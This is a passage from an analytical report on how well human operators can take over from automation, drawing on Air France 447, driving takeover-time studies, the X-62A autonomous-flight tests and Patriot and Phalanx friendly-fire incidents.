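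The stall warning also had a design flaw that showed only in a deep stall. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the angle measurement as invalid and stopped the warning, even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response to a stall, could then bring the warning back. At least twice, the flying pilot seems to have responded to its return by pulling up, which silenced it again.

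Another misleading cue came from the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer. The autopilot and automatic thrust would stay off until a pilot pressed a button, but the bars disappeared and then came back by themselves whenever their data became valid again. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they came back in a different mode with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA considers it likely that the flying pilot tried to follow them. A function that comes back by itself appears trustworthy, and a busy operator may not notice that its mode has changed. Oktenli's rule for restoring a weapon's permissions addresses this problem.

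The flying pilot may also have suffered from mode confusion. His colleague had read out the change to alternate law, but the BEA thinks he may not have understood what it meant and may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall. At one point he said he had the impression that they were flying very fast, which the vibration and the noise of the air could have reinforced. He reduced thrust, as a pilot would when flying too fast, and at another time set it to maximum, as a pilot might to escape a stall.

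When the captain came back, 97 seconds after the disconnection, he received a second handover under worse conditions. He had not seen the climb, and the altimeter showed a height close to the one at which he had left. The monitoring pilot told him that they had "tried everything". He needed an account of the previous minute and a half to work out what was wrong, but there was no time for one. A more senior person brings experience but starts without any picture of the situation, as would a commander called to a weapon console in the middle of an attack.

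### Why the planned response did not happen

The two pilots were not unusual in failing to carry out the emergency manoeuvre. The BEA compared them with crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise on earlier flights, and none of those crews had carried it out either. Almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Their aircraft had still stayed close to their flight paths, and Airbus, Air France and the authorities concluded that the procedure kept the risk under control, although crews were not using it. A fallback can build up a good safety record if conditions are usually mild enough for a failed handover to do no harm.

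The two co-pilots had practised with unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier. In that exercise, the readings disagreed but no stream of failure messages appeared, and the pilots knew roughly what to expect. They had never practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude in a real aircraft. Their few stall exercises had taken place at low altitude. The BEA attributes the first violent stick movements partly to the *startle effect*, the disruption of thought and movement that follows a surprise. This effect is hard to reproduce in a simulator when the trainee is waiting for a failure.

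Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the probes with another model because of earlier incidents, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. Safety planners had classed the loss of speed information as a failure that pilots would rapidly diagnose and manage, but this was still an assumption. The BEA's criticism of that assumption applies well beyond airliners. Designers who rely on a crew assume that it will first stabilise the aircraft and then find the right procedure. The crew of flight 447 could not find the right procedure because they had not stabilised the aircraft.

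In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the judges found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and informed airline crews poorly, and that Air France had neglected training. They did not rule out pilot error, but held that the crew had been insufficiently prepared for an "extremely complex failure". The BEA had called the same failure "simple", using the quotation marks itself. Both descriptions are fair, because the loss of three speed readings is a simple failure once the pilot knows about it, but a complex one to infer from a series of alarms. The verdict is not final, because both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026),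 which adds that the crash led to new rules on speed sensors and pilot training.

### Why watching is poor preparation for taking over

The psychologist Bainbridge described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 26 years before the crash. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch automatic controls and step in when something goes wrong. She pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how strongly to act and when. An experienced operator who has only been watching may therefore have become an inexperienced one, and may make the process swing back and forth when taking over. Flight 447's pilot did something similar when he moved the stick almost from one stop to the other and kept the aircraft rolling from side to side.

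Besides skill, an operator who no longer controls a process by hand loses a running picture of its state and of what will probably happen next. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who has to act at once must do so with very little information. People also cannot stay alert indefinitely for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do this part of the monitoring, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails.

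In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach decisions, and then made the system fail. People with poorer awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the program's answers. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

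This suggests giving the operator part of the job instead of all or none of it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this idea by comparing several ways to divide work between a person and a computer. Requiring a weapon operator to approve each engagement keeps them somewhat involved, though after hundreds of correct recommendations, approving may become as passive as watching.

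Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time is available. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a process has to be kept stable, as an aircraft in flight does, but can be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. With somewhat less time, operators can "buy time" with responses practised until they need little thought. If a failure develops within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. She also says that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

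### How long drivers take

Researchers have run far more takeover experiments with automated cars than with aircraft or weapons. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. The car then requests a takeover or an obstacle appears, and researchers measure the time until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathers 520 average times from 129 such studies. It also summarises an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which 87 takeover times from 25 studies ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds, with a mean of 2.96 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds.

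Circumstances account for much of that spread. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over later when the situation was less urgent, when they were holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes, and when the takeover was their first in the experiment. Drivers also took longer after only a visual request, or none at all, than after a sound or a vibration. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also associates alerts with takeover times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's line of sight, with times about 15% shorter.

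Drivers also tend to use the time they are given. In Eriksson and Stanton's review, the average takeover took 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds before the car reached its limit, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. In another experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. These times partly reflect how urgent drivers thought the takeover was, so they don't prove that a quick driver was ready or that a slow one couldn't have acted sooner. According to one review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, less than 7 seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

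An average is also a poor basis for a safety margin. If designers allow exactly the average time, a large share of operators will be late. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average needed about 29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also tended to have a wider spread. Two members of that group, Martens and Zhang, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions come from the outliers, and that the group's analysis measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well.

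### Hands on the controls and understanding restored

When the autopilot disconnected on flight 447, the pilot announced that he had the controls and moved the stick almost immediately. Judged by the time to first input, as in the car experiments, the handover was excellent. But the BEA estimates that the crew needed about ten seconds to recognise even that something had happened to the speeds, and believes that they probably never understood the rest of the problem.

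How a designer measures the operator's response time can determine whether a weapon's fallback looks feasible. In the earlier example of a missile approaching a ship, the crew had 13.3 seconds but needed 16: 8 to understand the situation, 4 to decide and 4 for the machine's delays. If a designer replaced the operator's 12 seconds with the 3-second average from the driving studies, the total would fall to 7 seconds and the handover would seem to fit. If the operator instead needed 10 seconds to see what was wrong, as the crew of flight 447 did, and 4 more to decide, the total would be 18 seconds, nearly 5 too many. A single crew's response is not enough to set a standard, but it suggests that the 8 seconds in the example were not pessimistic.

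The car results probably predict the direction of effects in weapons better than their size. A sound that alerts a driver would presumably alert a gunner too, and practice would presumably help both. But a driver who looks up sees the road directly, and braking is often sensible even before the driver fully understands the situation. A weapon operator usually sees the outside world through sensors, which may be the ones that have just failed, and holding fire, the equivalent of braking, is not always safe. The operator may have to identify an object as well as avoid it, as Patriot crews did in 2003 when they had to tell missiles from friendly aircraft on a screen.

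Other differences favour the weapon crew. Volunteers in a simulator have little training for a takeover, while soldiers can drill for one every week. Loss of manual skill also matters less for an operator who only decides whether to allow an engagement, because they can't destabilise the weapon through clumsy handling as a pilot can destabilise an aircraft. But loss of judgement matters more, and so does surprise, because an enemy may cause the failure deliberately and attack at the same moment.

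### The X-62A

The US Air Force has tested learned software in a cockpit under nearly the opposite conditions. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that its computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. It was later upgraded to test software that flies by itself. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that programs from three companies and a university laboratory had flown it in a project called Air Combat Evolution. The project saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft. A safety pilot was on board during the flights to take control if anything went wrong.

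The X-62A first dogfought F-16s with human pilots in autumn 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). The safety pilots could disengage the AI without relying on it, and the U.S. Air Force says they never had to during the dogfights. It also says that the high risk and the lack of such independent control had historically kept machine learning out of this kind of flying.

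The arrangement resembles a Simplex design with the roles of Auto GCAS reversed, since the pilot is both monitor and backup. A human monitor can notice dangers that no engineer wrote into a rule, but must notice them in time. Suppose the software turns towards another aircraft 500 metres away and the distance shrinks by 250 metres per second, which leaves 2 seconds before a collision. A pilot who disengages the software after 1 second has 1 second left to turn away, but a pilot who needs 3 seconds, about the average for a driver, is too late.

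The absence of interventions is encouraging about the software, but it means the handover was not tested in combat manoeuvres. It is also weak evidence about rare faults. Over a hypothetical 20 engagements, a program with a 14% chance of needing rescue in each one would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without help.

Even a long series of successful interventions would be hard to generalise from, because a safety pilot on a test flight is about as well prepared as a human backup can be. The pilot knows which software is flying and what the next manoeuvre should look like, and has no competing task. Because the software is new and engineers are still rewriting it, the pilot also has little reason to become complacent. These are almost the conditions under which Zhang and colleagues found the shortest takeover times: the situation is urgent, the pilot is watching the task and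 a takeover is not a surprise. Following the manoeuvre closely also gives the pilot the up-to-date picture that Bainbridge's operators came in early to acquire. Finally, the pilot can reach safety simply by breaking off the practice fight and flying away. The pilots of flight 447 had been cruising uneventfully for hours, had no warning of the failure and had no such simple way to reach safety.

An operational crew would be somewhere between the two, and would probably become more like the Air France crew as the software improved. After a hundred flights without a fault, a pilot has good reason to spend the time on other tasks, such as planning the attack or directing other aircraft. The pilot would also fly less by hand. A takeover time measured with test pilots in the first months would then underestimate how long later crews need, unless those crews regularly practised with unexpected failures.

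On 3 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A while its software manoeuvred against a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls, and that a safety pilot accompanies every autonomous flight of the aircraft. DARPA says the combat manoeuvre demonstrations continued in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine expected the work to help shape the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. At the time, the Air Force planned to field more than a thousand of these uncrewed jets within a decade. Any human override of them will have to come from outside the aircraft.

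## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The crew of a Patriot missile battery sits in a control station on the ground, in the same unit as the radar and launchers, and unlike a pilot sees targets only as symbols on a screen. During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing all three airmen aboard, and the pilot of another jet fired on a battery whose radar had locked on to it. After the first shootdown, commanders introduced a fallback to stop the batteries from firing automatically. The second shootdown happened when an officer lifted that fallback, apparently without realising that the battery would then fire.

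### From radar track to launch

Patriot's radar detects and tracks an object, and software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification signal. The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. In the identification system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends a coded signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply can mean that the aircraft is hostile, that its transponder is broken or that the battery lacks the right codes.

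The next step depends on the mode, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems. In semi-automatic mode a human is in the loop, and the system can't attack without the crew's approval. In automatic mode the human is on the loop, and the system attacks unless the crew intervenes. The crew can also put the launchers on standby or abort a missile in flight.

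Hawley mainly criticizes the automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the software decides. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the traffic is denser and harder to identify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, because the engagements moved too fast for people to take part in each step. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

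In 2003 the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Both of the jets they shot down were being treated as missiles when the engagement process began.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that meant an anti-radiation missile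 was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado happened to meet them as it descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

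A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the misclassification, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that triggers no cockpit warning. The Tornado crew could follow the procedures for flying home with a broken IFF only if they knew it was broken. Mode 1 might have served as a backup, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes, and that a better view of the surrounding air traffic would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

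The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters. It did not state in the published summary whether the weapon was in automatic or semi-automatic mode, though it described the crew as launching the missile. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq was "largely automatic". In either mode the crew had about one minute to decide, more than four times as long as the ship's crew had in the earlier example. A minute is ample time to withhold approval or press a button, but the crew lacked information that would have given them a reason to do so.

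The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But if the symbol had correctly shown a missile, waiting would have let it get closer to the crew's own radar. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had also focused on recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

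US and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder failure and five that concerned the battery's software, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures. The British list is more useful to a designer, because transponders will sometimes fail and the five battery factors determined what happened when this one did.

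### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley describes this as a way to leave the system in automatic mode but keep it from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target. A second look might well have saved the Tornado, since a short delay would probably have corrected the classification.

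As a fallback, standby restrains the launchers but leaves the radar running, so a battery that its own crew considers safer can look just as dangerous to everyone else. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot, believing that the battery was an enemy one, fired a missile at it. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, records no injuries. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives neither the battery's mode nor the status of its launchers. A pilot can detect a radar lock but cannot tell whether the launchers are on standby, and has little time to find out. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

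One of the worried pilots was Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy lieutenant who flew an F/A-18C from the carrier Kitty Hawk. In his last e-mail home, reported by UPI (2003), he said avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns. On 2 April a Patriot missile shot him down near Karbala as he returned from a mission.

This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that resembled ballistic missiles. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation blamed errors at two batteries. Both had told a command centre that they had detected an incoming missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before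 shootdown*. If the radars were interfering with each other, the two reports had a common cause, so the second did almost nothing to confirm the first.

The tactical director, the officer in charge of tactics at battalion headquarters, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare. But the batteries under him were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or had forgotten in the rush. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system had a target, a weapon and standing permission to fire, so the first available launcher fired before anyone could take a second look.

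The missile was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker for the final approach. Hawley believes the seeker failed to find the ballistic missile and found White's jet instead. The Defense Science Board, and Hawley in his earlier papers, wrote that the F/A-18 itself was misclassified as a ballistic missile. If Hawley's later account is right, neither the crew nor the software had selected the jet when the missile left the launcher, so even if the crew had reviewed the symbols on the screen perfectly, they would have been checking the wrong object.

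Standby held fire only while the launchers stayed in it. The battery had separate settings for engagement mode and launcher status, and standby changed only the launcher status. The order to make the launchers ready therefore restored all of the weapon's permissions at once, though it sounded like preparation. To get a second look before firing, the crew had to switch to semi-automatic mode first, and someone had to remember this when a ballistic missile seemed to be on its way. An interlock could have switched the system to semi-automatic mode whenever launchers came off standby. Oktenli's rule that a weapon should recover its permissions deliberately would have required something similar.

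### Whether anyone could have aborted

The crew could still abort the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided that there had been enough evidence after the launch to do so, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. NBC News reports that Central Command also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley thought the reprimand was unjustified and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

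To abort in time, the director would have had to notice that his order had caused a launch, work out that the track was false or that a friendly jet was nearby, and send the command before the missile arrived. Hawley gives no flight time, so it is hard to say whether a well-prepared crew could have done this. But the chance to abort came at the end of a sequence in which everyone believed they were under missile attack, so a launch would have looked correct. An abort function helps an operator who already suspects a mistake, so it could do little for this director.

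### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days of the campaign. Two wrongful shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights, which sounds like an impressive record for an identification system. Over the same month, however, the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Two of the 11 targets they fired at were therefore friendly, or 18%. (Ding arrives at 25% of 12 by including the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.)

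As with the sensor alarms earlier, the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft was high because real threats were scarce. If the software had made one mistake instead of two, one in ten engagements would still have hit a friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and the software had still made two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for this war. It added that, with about 60 batteries deployed, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

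A Patriot operator in 2003 could not have known the 18% figure in advance, but it was no secret that there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. That was a good reason to doubt any single symbol, yet crews learned to trust the system without question.

### Hawley's case against relying on supervisors

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment when their work consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that others had made years before, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) summarises the findings.

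The Patriot's designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to "take care of" the rest. Nobody worked out exactly what the rest was, or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but engineers did not fully fix this and trainers did not teach crews about it. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which made crews fast at routine actions and confident that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the consoles. Hawley argues that automation bias was close to inevitable by the time the war began. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

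By 2017 Hawley had gone further. He argued, much as Bainbridge had about industrial plants, that people who mostly watch a weapon can't be relied on to stay alert or to step in well. He concluded that expecting reliable supervision from them is in many respects unreasonable, and that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic, even with somebody at the controls.

Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper on automation in air defence. He recalls that a senior specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Although this is his own recollection, it makes the charge of hindsight weaker against him than against the board that wanted the reprimand.

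The F/A-18 shootdown fits his argument well, since the officer had lost track of what the automation was set to do. The Tornado shootdown fits it less well, because the crew had a minute, followed their rules and probably did what most alert crews would have done with the same screen. Ding argues that more experienced operators would not have reduced the risk by much, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the software. He puts most of the blame on the way the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed Patriot, with operators trying it out only when the design was almost finished. Two shootdowns also can't show how often supervisors fail, because there is no crash to investigate when a crew correctly stops an engagement.

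### The missiles that manual control might miss

Hawley warns that requiring a person to approve every launch, the obvious remedy, could overwhelm operators when many ballistic missiles arrive together. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to check and approve each engagement, the operator can approve only six. The other six get through and may kill people whom the system could have protected if it had been allowed to fire without approval.

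The Army already knew how deadly a missed missile could be. In the last days of the 1991 war, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Ding attributes the failure to a timing error in software that had run too long without a restart. Slow operators did not cause it, but the deaths show what a crew risks by holding fire. In 2003 the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

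After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a request can go up the chain of command and an answer can come back. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against an attack.

The objection is strongest when many missiles arrive at once or approval must come from far away. It is weaker when a crew member approves one launch from the console, and Iraq fired an average of about one missile every three days at the areas Patriot was defending. The computer can still calculate the interception and aim the weapon, so the crew member only has to approve the launch. Even against a single missile, the crew member has little time to do so, but asking another headquarters would take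 longer.

A rule that let the software fire automatically at missiles but required approval for aircraft would have saved neither jet, because the system had classified both as missiles. When a weapon's own classification of a target determines whether it needs approval to fire, a classification error can remove that requirement. Switching to automatic mode only when many missiles appear at once would fit Hawley's advice better, but ghost tracks could raise the count, and the crew would again have to remember which mode they were in.

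### Physical access

A crew beside its weapon, unlike a remote operator, can disable the hardware by hand if the software doesn't respond to commands, for example by cutting the power or disconnecting a launcher. This is a serious argument for keeping people close to automatic weapons, because they can limit how long a malfunction lasts without relying on the software that failed.

Physical access to the batteries prevented neither shootdown in 2003. It is useful only to someone who believes that the weapon is out of control, and both crews believed that it was defending them. Cutting the power is also too slow to help with a single wrong launch. Once the missile has gone, it stops only the next one, and might even disable the equipment needed to send an abort command. The F-16 pilot's attack was the only one of the three incidents in which anyone disabled a battery by force, and that attack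 was itself a mistake.

The presence of people allowed a pause after each failure. Ten days passed between the loss of the Tornado and that of the F/A-18, and no Patriot launched another missile in that campaign after the Air Force withdrew permission. Those restrictions were imposed through orders, and nobody had to disconnect a cable. Physical access would matter more if a weapon kept firing after its crew commanded it to stop. That did not happen in any of the three incidents, so they don't show how useful physical access would be in such a case.

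### What changed afterwards

In 2004 the Ministry of Defence was acting on the RAF board's recommendations. The commander who reviewed the board's work wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover all IFF failures. Both measures address the failure that the crew had been unable to see. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, more control for Patriot operators, and repairs to Mode 4, which had performed badly in training exercises long before the war.

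The Army replaced the standby arrangement with a function called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Weapon Safe has the same practical effect as putting launchers on standby, but operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a target. This fixes the flaw that killed White, as long as the crew leaves the function on.

Training has changed less. As of 2017, trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications, and the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and routine transfers still moved people off the consoles before they became fully proficient. The Air Force kept authority over Patriot launches. Hawley reports that crews still had similar incidents in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the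 script and they faced something they had never seen. In 2024, Ding credited the Army with better software and displays but thought it had not reformed how it buys and develops such systems.

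## Automatic guns with a manual setting: Phalanx, Lohatla and the Korean border

Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute to judge a target. Sailors on a ship defended by a Phalanx gun may have only a few seconds, so they exercise most of their control beforehand, by choosing the gun's mode. Many automatic guns have one mode in which the gun can fire by itself and another in which a person decides when it fires and may also have to aim it.

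### Phalanx

The US Navy and its allies use Phalanx, a 20 mm gun with its own radar, as a ship's last defence against missiles. It can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, although earlier versions fired at most 3,000. The gun holds fire in standby, but in automatic engagement mode it tracks and shoots at whatever its software classifies as a threat, with a human on the loop. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) describes a setting in which the gun can open fire two seconds after detecting a target.

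Suppose a missile approaches at 300 m/s, the gun's radar detects it 2 km away, and the gun must open fire before the missile is within 1 km. That leaves 1,000 ÷ 300 = 3.3 s. The gun needs 2 s, so a person who had to approve the shot would have 1.3 s, less than half the average time drivers took in the simulator studies. But if another radar on the ship spots the missile at 10 km, the crew has 30 s, and even the operator in the original example, who needed 12 s, could approve the shot in time.

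A navy can therefore require approval for each engagement only if its ships usually get early warning. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most existing weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves are defensive. Armed forces supervise these weapons and intend them to fire without approval only when people would react too slowly.

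An operator supervising the gun can do little about a burst that has already begun. If the operator takes one second to recognise a mistake and stop a gun that fires 50 rounds a second, it will already have fired 50 rounds.

A crew can avoid that risk by leaving the gun in standby, but someone then has to notice the threat and switch modes in time. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the Phalanx in standby only about a minute before the first missile hit. A lookout saw that missile coming and reported it to the ship's combat information centre, but nobody passed the report to the tactical action officer there. The second missile hit 20 to 30 seconds after the first, so the crew might have had time to change modes, but their ship had just been struck. Automatic mode would have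 removed the need for the lookout's report to reach the right officer within seconds, though the gun might still have failed to detect or hit the missiles.

### A burst at the wrong object

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was with the battleship USS Missouri and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester off an Iraqi-occupied island. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode. Iraqi forces on the coast launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which Gloucester shot down. Missouri had also released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that lures missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx, two to three miles away, then fired a short burst at the chaff, with Missouri beyond it.

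Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Most had lost so much energy that they bounced off, but one went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* records that "for some reason" the gun "malfunctioned" while in automatic engagement mode.

The most likely cause is a failure of target recognition, because the gun fired at a decoy. A chaff cloud hangs almost still, so software designed to stop fast missiles should have rejected it, and the department does not explain why it didn't. The automatic mode made the mistake dangerous, since no person had to approve the burst, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that Missouri's crew had switched her four Phalanxes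 from standby to automatic, and none of them fired. It also reports that the Silkworm was out of range of Jarrett's gun, so the automatic mode brought Jarrett no benefit in this attack, though her crew could not know whether a second missile would follow.

Putting the gun on standby would have prevented the burst but would have left the ship without its last defence. Blocking fire in the direction of friendly ships is a narrower remedy. It doesn't require anyone to react quickly, but it opens a gap through which a missile could approach, and the gap has to move whenever the ships do.

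### An order given too early

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6E Intruder with its Phalanx. The jet was towing a target for the gun. Both airmen ejected, and the destroyer's crew picked them up within minutes.

At first a mechanical fault seemed possible. Japanese defence officials said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane. In October, however, Japan's Defense Agency blamed two officers after an investigation. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the ship had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain did not notice the mistake.

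The Yugiri case was thus mainly a human error, although the gun was also aimed at the wrong object. A person authorised the shot, as a human in the loop is supposed to, but skipped the check that made the authorisation worth having. The exercise was meant to test how quickly the ship would respond to a threat, which gave the crew a reason to hurry.

How much time the crew had depends on the length of the tow cable, and US and Japanese officials gave very different figures. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 m/s. If the target was 2.5 miles behind it, as US officials said, the gap was about 23 seconds and the crew could have waited for the jet to pass. If the cable was 100 metres long, as a Japanese defence official told Reuters, the gap was about 0.6 seconds, too short for waiting to help. The American figure is easier to believe, because live fire at something 100 metres behind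 a crewed aircraft would have left almost no margin for error.

The navy has since added infrared and daylight cameras to the Phalanx, aligned with the barrel. The War Zone notes that they help crews identify a target by sight. A camera is a useful second source because it usually fails for different reasons than a radar does, such as smoke, glare or darkness rather than jamming. It could have helped Yugiri's gunnery officer, who had time to look at a picture if the tow cable was long. It would have done little for Jarrett, whose gun fired automatically without anyone checking the target first.

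### Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa's Northern Cape. The gun was set to manual, which is supposed to remove the risks of automatic control.

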